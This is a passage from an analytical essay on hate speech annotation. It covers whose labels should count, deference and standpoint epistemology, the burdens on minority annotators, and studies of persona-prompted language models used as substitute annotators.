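This first step is likely to be weakest where in-group knowledge matters most. The wedding comment refers to the couple only as "them". If the system doesn't identify the comment as being about gay people, it won't look up how gay annotators would rate it.

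A single characteristic also reveals little about how someone will rate a post. The error in predicting individual ratings was 0.88, whether the model had no information about the annotators or knew only their race. Adding two survey answers, on social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem, reduced the error to 0.79, as much as a full set of demographic questions did. Fleisig and colleagues warn that predicted opinions should not replace recruiting people from the group, and suggest using the predictions to find posts that need more labels from its members.

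Jury learning predicted individual annotators' ratings more accurately, with an error of 0.61 against 0.69 for the best model in the 2023 study. But it needs a record of which annotator gave which ratings, and many datasets lack one. Both systems use language models that are now several generations old, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The 2026 HateXplain study could not test jury learning because that dataset does not record its annotators' demographics.

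### Three pools, three models

Dataset builders can avoid predicting a group's labels by hiring a whole panel from the group. In a 2022 study at Google, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings.

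The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if LGBTQ raters called 10 percent of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6 percent toxic. The African American and control pools did not differ significantly overall, but they differed more for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

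On about 12 percent of comments, however, each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These disagreements went in both directions. One comment said that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters found it toxic, but none of the control raters did. Four of the five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ raters did.

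These examples come from the 100 comments with the widest gaps. Chance probably accounts for some of the 12 percent, since five raters make a small panel. A second control pool would have shown how often two similar panels differ by this much.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a separate model on each pool's labels and tested all three on existing collections. The scores below give the chance that a model rates a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

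| Test collection | Control | LGBTQ | African American | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 | 0.664 |
| News comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

This is a fairer comparison than the one between the *ModelCitizens* classifiers, because none of the three pools supplied the test labels. The scores also don't depend on a model's threshold, so they reflect something close to sensitivity. They don't show a general advantage for in-group labels. The model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels did best of the three on HateCheck and worst on the news comments, while the African American pool's model did the opposite. But the news comments' gold labels came from general crowdworkers, which may have favoured models whose predictions matched the majority's view.

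### A question missing from the form

Keeping every label cannot preserve information that the builder never asked for, such as whether the answer depends on who wrote the post.

For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues started with tweets such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker" from people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned 109 tweets that used slurs without apparent contempt into templates and inserted eight different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators, meaning people whose gender falls outside social norms, then gave each post two labels, one for whether it would be harmful if a member of the group had written it and one for whether it would be harmful if an outsider had.

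The annotators labelled 15.5 percent of the posts harmful if the writer belonged to the minority and 82.4 percent harmful if the writer was an outsider. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which said that using a slur "in a pejorative way" or stereotyping a minority was harmful only when an outsider did it. The researchers also removed 88 cases in which annotators gave opposite answers, so their answer key leaves out some of the disagreement within the group.

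They tested the toxicity detectors Perspective and Detoxify and the language models GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral on the posts. All five did worst on 464 posts whose wording made it clear that a group member had written them, for example by using "us". None had an F1 score above 0.24 out of 1 on these posts, even when the researchers told the language models that the writer belonged to the group and gave them worked examples.

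F1 is low partly because so few of these posts were harmful, about 15 out of 464 judging by the published rates. If that count is right, GPT-3.5 caught 14 of the harmful posts when it had no information about the writer, but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The systems would probably fail less often on an ordinary sample, because Dorn and colleagues selected tweets that Detoxify already rated as highly toxic. All five systems date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models.

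The study does not trace the errors to particular training labels. But a detector trained on one label per text has little chance to learn that the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another.

### Prejudiced labels survive too

A dataset builder who keeps all the labels also keeps the prejudiced ones. Suppose four annotators flag "I don't like black doctors" as hateful and a fifth, who agrees with the statement, marks it harmless. A majority vote discards the fifth label. A soft label averages the five labels, which lowers the target from 1 to 0.8, and a model of individual annotators learns to reproduce the fifth annotator's label. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that if a user selects racist jurors, even by accident, the resulting model will be racist.

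Majority voting protects a dataset from prejudiced annotators only when they are outnumbered. If most of a panel believes the old accusation against gay men, the wedding comment's gold label will be "harmless". Storing every label would at least preserve the objections, but this does not mean that every label should have equal weight in training.

Fazelpour and Fleisher avoid part of the objection by counting only the loss of *relevant* disagreement as homogenization. The dataset builder still has to work out which disagreements are relevant, and the labels alone may mislead her. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues review older methods that estimate each annotator's trustworthiness from patterns in the labels. Such a method could wrongly rate in-group annotators who recognise an insult as careless, because they are in the minority and keep disagreeing with everyone else. Grouping annotators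 by agreement has a similar limitation, since people who label alike may share a standpoint, a prejudice or a low threshold for calling something hateful.

Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, offer a way to see which group of annotators a model's labels most resemble. They build a "fingerprint" of how each annotator labels, so they can compare people who labelled different posts, and then look for clusters. The model's builder can label some posts herself and see where she and the model fall among the clusters. She may find that the model's labels match those of people she considers prejudiced, but the comparison does not establish whose labels are right.

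To do that, she needs some posts whose meaning she knows from another source, such as their writers' private explanations. Fifty harmless posts would usually be enough to tell apart the two kinds of in-group annotator in the invented example, because one would wrongly flag about five of them and the other about 20.

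## Who should label hate speech, and how much should their judgement count?

Even if a test with known answers showed that gay annotators were the best judges of comments about gay people, a dataset builder would still have to decide how to use their labels. She could accept all their labels, give them extra weight, or only make sure that every panel included some gay annotators.

### Should outsiders defer?

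The first option is deference, which means accepting another person's judgement as one's own because of who they are. Most people defer to climate scientists, for example. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole call this "practical" deference, because a layperson with enough time could learn the science herself. They contrast it with "pure" deference, the philosopher Sarah McGrath's term for deferring on truths that a person has no other way of reaching.

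Some buildings mark their gender-neutral toilets with mermaids or aliens. In an example from the philosophers Pearlman and Williams, a non-binary person tells someone who isn't trans that these signs are harmful, even if well meant. Pearlman and Williams argue that the listener should normally accept this without hearing reasons, because members of marginalised groups know more about their own experiences of marginalisation. By the same argument, a builder should mark the wedding comment hateful if a gay annotator says it is, even though the form has no room for an explanation.

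In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries that people who follow this norm often defer to the wrong person. He describes a journalist who had been planning a story but offered it to him because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor and the son of skilled immigrants, and he did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

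Táíwò calls the wider problem "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control resources and agendas meant to serve the whole group. Annotation can also exclude a group's less advantaged members. Táíwò reports that 44 percent of the world's population lacks internet access, and none of those people could label posts on a crowdwork site. The annotators in *IYKYK* came from professional networks in artificial intelligence, so their sense of when a slur is friendly may differ from that of other people in the same communities.

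He concedes that deference is often an improvement, since the person who receives it may know more than anyone else in the room, but he would rather change who is in the room. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents noticed in 2014 that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad, while officials insisted it was safe. The residents recruited scientists and gave neighbours sampling kits to test what they had noticed. They showed that an official report was fraudulent without needing anyone to defer to them.

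Tilton and Toole, who are standpoint theorists, object to deference. Someone who accepts that the toilet signs are harmful, without understanding why, cannot explain it to anyone else or recognise a similar harm elsewhere. If deferring becomes a habit, she stops asking questions, and marginalised people have to do all the work of getting things right. They also think calls for deference usually rest on an assumption they reject, that outsiders could never understand. Tilton and Toole want outsiders to give marginalised people's testimony "special weight" and to treat a surprising claim as a reason to find out more.

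This objection is weaker against a builder with 50,000 posts to label. She can't investigate each one, so she has to rely on somebody's judgement, and even a majority vote depends on who happened to be on the panel. But she can investigate a sample of the surprising labels. If gay annotators repeatedly flag comments about keeping couples away from schools, she could learn about the old accusation behind them in one conversation and add a line to the guidelines.

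*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* contains a similar compromise. An inquirer who knows only people's social location should seek evidence from the oppressed. Once she can learn about their experience, motives and contacts directly, she should mostly rely on those instead. If two people belong to the same racial minority but only one has suffered discrimination, she should ask that one first. Recruiters following this advice would ask annotators whether they had received anti-gay abuse or discussed it with others, as well as whether they were gay.

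### How much is "special weight"?

Tilton and Toole do not put a number on special weight, but for annotation it is possible to calculate one. A label is strong evidence if the annotator gives it much more often to one kind of post than to the other. Take the invented annotators from the discussion of panels, where in-group annotators flag 90 percent of coded insults and outsiders flag 30 percent. Outsiders wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless posts, and in-group annotators wrongly flag either 10 or 40 percent. Each label then changes the odds that a post is hateful as follows:

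| Annotator | "Hateful" multiplies the odds by | "Harmless" divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 3 | 1.3 |
| In-group, wrongly flags 10% | 9 | 9 |
| In-group, wrongly flags 40% | 2.25 | 6 |

Suppose a post is equally likely to be a coded insult or harmless. If an in-group annotator of the more accurate kind flags it and four outsiders don't, the chance that it is an insult is about 77 percent, so her label outweighs theirs. If she calls it harmless and the four outsiders flag it, the chance is 90 percent, so their labels outweigh hers. Always deferring to her would therefore give the more likely answer in the first case but not in the second.

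The chance in the first case is only 45 percent for the in-group annotator who over-flags. Her "hateful" label should count for less than an outsider's, but her "harmless" label should count for far more. A builder who gave all labels from in-group annotators the same extra weight would miss this difference.

The calculation assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Four outsiders who all believe that a certain slur is always abusive will all misjudge a friendly use of it, so their four labels should count for little more than one. The builder also needs posts with known answers to estimate the rates.

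### Knowing better and having a say

Another reason to include targeted groups is that people who have to live with a rule should have some say in it, whether or not this improves accuracy. Tenants can reasonably expect a voice in their building's rules even if they know nothing about property management. Fazelpour and Fleisher focus on the benefits for knowledge, but note that including dissenting views is also a matter of fair procedure.

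Accuracy and fairness are both reasons to recruit marginalised annotators, but they can support different choices. Someone who wants accurate labels should look for the best judges, who might include a straight moderator with ten years' experience and exclude a gay man who has never thought about the subject. If the aim is fairness, that gay man has as much claim to be heard as an activist does. If a test showed that gay annotators were no more accurate than straight ones, fairness would still be a reason to recruit them.

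Táíwò observes that deference also appeals to people who are used to being ignored, because it gives them attention and respect. Those are good to give, but they don't make a label correct. A dataset builder who includes a group out of fairness therefore shouldn't advertise the dataset as more accurate because of it. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* leaves open whether moral reasons could justify something closer to full deference.

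Fairness also covers people other than the targets of hate speech. A platform's rule also affects the people whose posts it removes and the readers who no longer see those posts.

### Labels, rules and removals

Whose judgement should count depends partly on the task. The case for giving targeted groups a special role differs between labelling a post, writing the rule for labelling, and deciding whether to remove the post.

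For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), researchers hired 36 annotators, three for each combination of language and country. They chose people who knew the language and the local social context and had labelled data before. The annotators applied definitions based on the platform's policy, under which hate speech attacks a group defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. That list leaves out disability, so an annotator who recognised a coded insult for disabled people couldn't label the post as hate speech unless it also attacked one of the listed groups.

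Knowledge of a group's oppression helps annotators apply a rule that relies on them to recognise what is hateful. It also helps the people writing the rule decide which harms to mention. But some choices about the rule can't be settled by this knowledge, such as whether mocking a religion's beliefs counts as attacking its followers, and for these the argument from fairness matters more. Deciding whether to remove a post also means judging how bad it would be to delete a harmless one and whether a warning would be enough. A gay annotator can be right that the wedding comment is hateful without having any special authority on whether its writer should lose his account.

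### Finding the annotators

The most direct approach is to match annotators to the group a post is about. Bhandari thinks this depends on the task, and that a builder who wants annotators' own views should recruit insiders, while one with a precise codebook can use unrelated third parties. This is too simple, since annotators may need background knowledge to apply even a precise rule. Bhandari also cites a study of cyberbullying by Seunghyun Kim and colleagues, who compared third-party labels with labels from the people who wrote the posts. The third parties were less likely to notice implicit references to bullying. Kim and colleagues argued that the original victim would know more about the context than a random person who had once been bullied, so even a matched annotator may be a poor substitute for the person involved.

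Annotators still need this knowledge when they see more of the conversation. Amironesei and Díaz (2023), in *Relationality and Offensive Speech*, point out that extra context may be of little use to someone who doesn't understand the culture it comes from. They expect a queer annotator to understand queer slang better than other people, but only if she has enough context.

Annotators can be matched to the group under attack only if members of that group are available. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna and colleagues started from a list of 13 groups vulnerable to online hate and kept eight, partly because these were well represented on Prolific, the crowdwork site the study used. The usual sites have no annotators for many African languages. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, therefore recruited and trained native speakers, and had another native speaker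 check quality for each language. This ensures that annotators understand the words, but a native speaker may still be an outsider to the group under attack.

Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, because this makes annotators more likely to have reached the relevant standpoint. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse against women from Africa and the Levant, follows a similar approach. Its annotators were women from the regions who were native speakers and belonged to or consulted for partner organisations. Two women labelled the posts in each language, and a third, experienced in research on gendered disinformation, settled disagreements in consultation with the lead researcher.

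Those women probably knew more about the subject than a random sample of women would. But when two annotators disagreed, the final label depended largely on one expert, which is a kind of deference. If the dataset contained only the final labels, later users could not tell where she had overruled an annotator.

### Designing the task

Cercas Curry and colleagues propose letting annotators decline posts outside their experience, but annotators can do this only if they notice the gaps in that experience. *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), a study of 30 crowdworkers, suggests that the right questions could help them notice. The workers listed their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and thought about how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they marked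 the passages that had influenced them and explained how their background had shaped their reading.

Several workers described the limits of their knowledge. One wrote that she had no first-hand understanding of disability and tended to overlook disabled people's needs. In an annotation project, an answer like that would be a reason to send posts about disability to someone else.

Declining to label a post has drawbacks too. Workers paid per post lose money when they skip one, so they have a reason to guess. The posts that most people skip may also be the ones that most need a label. *Activating the Annotator* uses a less drastic option, in which annotators label every post and rate from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt to it. The builder could then check whether labels with high relevance ratings are more accurate.

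Fazelpour and Fleisher want builders to ask annotators to justify their labels. Builders would then have reason to give a label less weight if the argument for it is bad, and to trust it more if several people reach it for different reasons. Explaining a label can also make the annotator reconsider. One worker in Arzberger and colleagues' study first rated the job advertisement "very fair", then realised that its demand for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly.

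The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how often workers would have changed their minds anyway, and it had no answer key, so it can't show whether their revised answers were better. The texts were also advertisements written to contain cues about fairness, not hateful posts. *Activating the Annotator* describes a better design, in which some annotators reflect on their experience before labelling, while a control group answers questions about their identity only afterwards.

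Written reasons can be hard to use. Some workers in Arzberger and colleagues' study gave answers as short as "Women", which the researchers interpret as a choice not to put more effort into a personal and demanding task. Another left out her opinion because she thought it was obvious. A third criticised a text for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage with her gender, so a builder who relied on the tags would have misunderstood her.

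Collecting reasons is also expensive. The workers took an average of 32 minutes to judge two texts and earned £9 an hour, which comes to about £2.40 per label. At that rate, five labels for each of 10,000 posts would cost £120,000. This is probably an overestimate, since workers would need the introductory exercises only once, but the expense explains why Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for difficult or high-stakes cases.

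Fazelpour and Fleisher also recommend letting annotators talk to each other, or at least see each other's reasons. They cite research in which groups whose members disagreed did better at logic puzzles, because each side looked for evidence and scrutinised the other's case. They warn of friction, and of people keeping quiet to fit in.

The most detailed example comes from a project on news about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) brought together 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries. The participants labelled good practices in news articles and bad ones, such as blaming the victim, and discussed the articles in small online groups.

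The discussions changed the categories as well as the labels. Participants added a category for using the passive voice to excuse a killer, which is common in Spanish-language reports. They also noticed that the English example "passionate outburst" had been translated into Spanish as "crimen pasional", a phrase with a history of excusing such killings. In one group, participants found six problems in an article that the organisers had labelled in advance as a demonstration.

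The workshop participants could not agree on everything. Some news organisations name victims to honour them, while Korean media usually avoid doing so to protect the family's privacy, and some Indigenous peoples consider naming the dead deeply disrespectful. Gao and colleagues stopped seeking a single set of categories for everyone and aimed instead for "tactical consensus", a working agreement for a particular purpose and context. This was easier in the Spanish-language workshop, where most people came from Latin America, than in the English-language one, where they came from all over the world. The researchers acknowledge that shared feminist commitments also made agreement easier. Annotators with opposing politics might have found it much harder to agree.

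The project took about ten months. Some 45 people attended the later workshops, and 28 of them then labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 in total. By comparison, Suvarna and colleagues collected about 40,000 labels. The project's researchers did not compare their participants' labels with those of people working alone, so the project is better evidence that discussion improves a set of categories than that it improves individual labels.

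This suggests using discussion early and on a small scale. A builder could have 20 people talk through 200 difficult posts, rewrite the guidelines with them, and then have a larger group label the remaining posts independently. She would need to collect labels before and after each discussion to tell whether the annotators learned something from each other or just followed the most confident speaker.

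### Political objections

Bhandari's sample definition of hate against sexual minorities explicitly leaves out dominant groups, and a critic may ask who gave the dataset's builder the authority to exclude them. The objection is fair, but it applies to every hate speech dataset, since nobody can define attacks on groups without saying which groups. Standpoint theory makes the problem somewhat easier, because the advantages it describes are local. A builder can ask whom a post is about and who is likely to know most about that kind of attack, without ranking groups by how oppressed they are.

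The practical choices deserve more suspicion than they usually get. When dataset builders choose groups partly by who is available on a crowdwork site, as with *ModelCitizens*, people from small or poor groups can lose their say without anyone having argued that they should. Builders should publish the list of groups they considered and their reasons for dropping any.

**What if marginalised groups disagree?** Some gay annotators might read the comment "No gay person is safe in a Muslim neighbourhood" as an expression of fear, while some Muslim annotators might read it as an attack on them. Deferring to the marginalised doesn't resolve this disagreement, and annotators who are both gay and Muslim might also disagree among themselves. It works better to give special weight to relevant experience. The comment makes a claim about Muslims, so Muslim annotators' experience bears more directly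 on whether it repeats a familiar slander, while gay annotators may know more about whether such fears are common. The builder can record both groups' judgements. If the labelling rule still doesn't settle whether a sincere fear can be hate speech, the people who write it have to decide.

Recruiting through advocacy groups selects people with strong views, who may see hate where others see disagreement. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that activists flag more overall. In one study, Waseem's, they flagged fewer tweets than the crowdworkers did. But activists could be careful about slurs and still treat a political opinion they dislike as hateful.

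Tilton and Toole warn against dismissing marginalised people who challenge progressive views as victims of false consciousness, because this protects those views from legitimate criticism. A builder who followed this advice would recruit through organisations with different politics, such as a conservative gay group and a radical one. She could then see which labels depend on politics and which both groups agree on.

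If the most easily offended annotator always decides, platforms will remove more speech, including opinions that people have every right to express. This is a serious objection to flagging a post whenever anyone objects, but a weaker one to relying on people who judge well, because they also recognise harmless speech. Amironesei and Díaz cite a study by Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues in which drag queens' tweets were rated as more likely to be toxic than those of white supremacists. Drag queens often use mock insults among themselves, and annotators who knew this could have protected their freedom of expression.

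Amironesei and Díaz also oppose basing guidelines on "common decency", because the majority's idea of decent language tends to count against minorities' ways of speaking. Even so, annotators from targeted groups may have good judgement and still prefer a low threshold for labelling a post as hate speech. A platform can use their labels without adopting their threshold, as long as it decides separately whether to remove a post.

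### What the work costs annotators

Matching posts to annotators from the targeted group exposes those annotators to more abuse. Suppose 10 out of 100 annotators are gay, and 1,000 anti-gay posts need five labels each. Each gay annotator reads about 50 of the posts if the dataset builder assigns them at random, but 500 if only gay annotators label them.

Reading hate speech can cause vicarious trauma, which is psychological harm from repeated contact with other people's suffering. Annotators for *ALTO* were trained to limit this harm before they started. *A Hate Speech Classifier Trained to Predict a Distribution of Ratings* (Edmundson, 2023) describes a pilot in which members of the Rainbow (LGBTQ+) community labelled hateful comments about their own community. The project needed a substantial process of survey redesign and ethics approval, partly because the work could harm participants.

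Asking annotators to draw on their experience can add to the distress. In Arzberger and colleagues' study, one worker became emotional when he remembered his childhood, and a white worker felt guilty about her advantages. Gao and colleagues found that being with others helped. Participants who were angry about sensational headlines could say so to people who felt the same, and the organisers later set up a group chat and weekly meetings. Participants also chose how much to do, and many stopped after the workshops. Crowdworkers who label alone and need the money lack this support and have little freedom to stop.

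The annotators in the 2026 moderation study earned between $5 and $24 an hour, depending on their country, education and experience. Gao and colleagues paid $60 for a preparatory meeting and a workshop, and $100 to participants who also led a group. For the later labelling, they paid everyone $40, plus $50 to $150 for those who labelled at least five articles. They chose this system because paying strictly by the article would have rewarded speed and ignored the emotional effort. Their universities were poorly equipped to pay people in so many countries, so some payments arrived late and the researchers had to advance money themselves.

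A builder who recruits people because of what they know should pay them as experts. Otherwise she is relying on their expertise while treating the work as unskilled. If she pays per post, asking annotators to write out their reasons also lowers their hourly pay unless the rate covers the extra time. Writing the 50-word minimum in *Activating the Annotator* would take most people far longer than ticking a box.

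Matching annotators to posts puts their privacy at risk, because a builder has to know who is gay, Muslim or disabled. In some countries, gay annotators could be arrested if a list of them leaked. Arzberger and colleagues warn that someone who combines enough details can identify people even from data without names. One of their workers was uncomfortable about sharing personal information until she was assured that Prolific would not pass it on. Another found it easier to be open because he was alone at his computer and anonymous.

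Guessing people's identities from their behaviour would avoid the awkward questions, but it can mislabel people and takes away their choice about how to describe themselves. Amironesei and Díaz cite research by Foad Hamidi and colleagues on software that guesses people's gender, which can misgender trans people.

Privacy also conflicts with openness about disagreement. To find out whether a minority recognised something the majority missed, researchers need to know which annotator gave which label, and something about that annotator. But with only three women working on each language, as in *ALTO*, a colleague might work out who wrote what. Waseem protected the activists by treating them as one annotator, which made it impossible to compare them with each other. A dataset builder could instead publish the individual labels with broad group information, keep the detailed answers in a secure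 archive for approved researchers, and tell annotators about both before they agree to take part.

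## Can a language model stand in for annotators from targeted groups?

A language model can label thousands of posts without anyone having to read the abuse or tell an employer that they are gay. Social media platforms increasingly use such models for moderation, according to *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026). *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) warns against replacing people with models, but accepts that there may be a case for it when a study would otherwise cost too much or expose participants to distressing material. A dataset builder who wants to know how gay people judge the wedding comment may therefore be tempted to ask a model.

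### How persona prompting works

The usual method is persona prompting, in which a researcher describes a person and tells the model to answer as that person would. For the wedding comment, the prompt might be:

> You are a gay man who labels data. Is the following comment hate speech? Answer yes or no. "Lovely couple. Just keep them away from the school."

Describing the annotator as a gay man in the prompt changes the probabilities of the model's answers without retraining it. This happens because the training text contained associations between gay men and certain opinions. Those associations may come from gay men or from what other people write about them. Researchers measure the effect of the description by running the same prompt without it and comparing the answers.

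### In-group and out-group personas

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested whether a model labels hate speech better when its persona belongs to the targeted group. They took 1,200 statements about six groups from Toxigen, the machine-written collection that *ModelCitizens* also drew on. For statements about Muslims, for example, the model played either a Muslim or a Catholic. Short personas named only the identity. For richer ones, the researchers' system looked up the statement's subject on Wikipedia and invented a character with a history and opinions.

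They had three hypotheses: in-group personas would be more accurate, they would flag more posts, and richer personas would do better than short ones. The paper reports support for all three, but its figures are less favourable. These are the average F1 scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash across the six groups:

| Persona | Short | Richer |
|---|---|---|
| In-group | 0.658 | 0.738 |
| Out-group | 0.630 | 0.707 |
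| None | 0.705 | – |

Gemini was more accurate with a short in-group persona than with a short out-group one for all six groups, though by only 0.004 for posts about Jewish people. It was more accurate still with no persona, again for all six. The researchers also tested richer personas on both Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini, and the in-group version was more accurate in eight of 12 comparisons.

The short personas mainly raised the model's threshold for labelling a post hateful. Without a persona, Gemini caught about 50 percent of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 7 percent of the harmless ones. In-group personas lowered these figures to 41 and 4 percent, and out-group personas to 36 and 4 percent. The model's ability to distinguish hateful from harmless posts (d′) hardly changed, at roughly 1.5 without a persona, 1.5 with in-group personas and 1.4 with out-group personas.

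Models given in-group personas missed less hate speech in 12 of 18 comparisons and raised more false alarms in 10. With short personas, they raised more false alarms for only three groups, by about one post in 100 in each case.

Richer personas improved Gemini's scores, but by almost the same amount for in-group and out-group personas, so the improvement may come from the background information rather than the identity. The method is also circular. For a post arguing that people born abroad should not be allowed to live in the United States, the system generated Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a devout Catholic who is "wary of unchecked immigration". If the prompt already contains the character's opinion on the subject, the label mostly reflects the views the system attributes to Catholics.

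The gold labels came from Mechanical Turk workers, not from panels of the targeted groups, so even if the in-group personas had clearly scored higher, this would have shown only that they matched those workers more closely.

### Do models learn about groups or about individuals?

A builder could train a model on real annotators' labels instead of relying on the associations it already has. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Demographics*, using about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people who had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

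When the model predicted how familiar annotators would label new texts, demographic facts helped a little and the annotator's identification number helped much more. Adding the demographic facts to the number made no further difference. For new annotators, the demographic facts gave almost no benefit.

Orlikowski and colleagues then checked whose labels the demographic facts had helped to predict. Predictions improved most for annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data, and did not improve consistently for those who shared a common combination. The model had mostly used the demographic facts to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Black woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her labelling habits without learning anything about Black women in general.

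In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) found that demographic information can help predict how new annotators will label hate speech, but only under certain conditions. The information helps when annotators mostly agree about the training posts but disagree about the test posts, and when the training data are plentiful and include people with similar backgrounds. Even in a favourable case, it raised a model's score only from 64.7 to 66.0, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Adding it to the prompts of three small models lowered the score in five of six tests.

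Annotators' attitudes may be more useful to a model than their demographics. Jiang and colleagues found that models predicted annotators' sexism labels better when the prompt briefly described the annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics. This fits the evidence that attitudes predict people's labels better than identity does.

### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of 3,200 people. For each of 16 identities, they collected answers from people with that identity and from outsiders imitating them, then checked which set the models' answers resembled more.

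When asked what life in America is like for a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision, models answering as that person were usually closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers. Wang and colleagues call this *misportrayal*. They attribute it to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from a sighted person writing about blind people. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 answering as a person with impaired vision mentioned not being able to see images of crowds at the border, as though blindness would dominate the person's view of every subject.

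They also found *flattening*, in which a model's answers vary less than real people's. Training rewards a model for producing likely text, so unusual opinions tend to disappear. When they sorted responses into five categories, 100 from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Its non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while some real participants explained that not all non-binary people use "they". Making the output more random did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 began producing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

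Wang and colleagues connect these problems with standpoint epistemology, because a model that speaks for a group can displace people who know its situation from experience. But they did not find misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, and they think some uses of models for annotation are acceptable. That test included only three messages, so the result is weak evidence that using models to label messages is safe.

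### Results from 2026

The models in that study date from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models. Without a persona, the models' ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. When instruction-tuned models were told to answer as a Black annotator, their offensiveness ratings moved further from those of real Black annotators.

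The personas exaggerated how offensive Black and female annotators found the comments. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.05 more offensive than the average annotator, but the Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet the female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.04. Anyone who used these personas to make up for missing minority annotators would add some of the "amplified harm" that Suvarna and colleagues found in ratings by people outside the targeted group.

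Yang and colleagues gave three models 500 posts from HateXplain and found that personas often made little difference. Krippendorff's alpha between personas of different races was 0.83 or 0.84 for two models and 0.64 for the third. Real people who share an identity can agree far less, as the judges of reclaimed slurs did. The most accurate persona often did not belong to the targeted group. For posts about religion, it was a political centrist in one model and a White person in another, while the third model did best with no persona. All three models tended to overstate how hateful posts were, whereas Gemini had missed half the hate in Toxigen, so a builder has to check a model's threshold on the kind of posts she works with.

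Larger models have not solved this. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Personas gave the least consistent results of the prompting methods they tried, and often the worst. The table shows how far GPT-5.2's estimates of different age groups' average offensiveness ratings were from the real averages, in percentage points:

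| Method | All age groups | People aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Persona | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| A few labelled examples | 14.2 | 24.5 |
| Corrected with 200 human labels, chosen at random | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Corrected with 200 human labels, more from groups the model misjudges | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The last two methods compare the model's labels with people's labels on a sample and use the difference to correct the model's average. Using 200 human labels removed most of the error, which is a strong argument for combining models with people. But the correction applies to a group's average over many posts and can't identify which individual posts the model got wrong, so it can't supply gold labels. It also spares annotators less work than it might seem to, because the groups that models misjudge are often marginalised, and their members would do more of the remaining labelling.

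### The best case for using models

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, think that models are more useful when they don't play a person. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the views of at least 50 members of each group. A model's single estimate of women's views was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. Models were also more accurate than individual people, including members of the group, who guessed what the group would think.

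This is possible because a few labels give a poor estimate of a group's average. Suppose 60 percent of women would call a comment toxic. The share among four randomly chosen women would typically differ from that by about 24 percentage points. A model can therefore be as accurate as four women and still be off by 24 points. The builder can reduce the error by asking more women, but querying the same model again barely helps because it tends to repeat its mistake.

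For a developer who can afford only three labels per post, the model's estimate may still be the better choice. But its advantage is least certain for the groups that are hardest to recruit. In a second dataset, the model's errors grew as groups became smaller or more specific. People were also better than most models at identifying which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend using human annotators for small, close-knit groups and having people regularly check the model's estimates for other groups.

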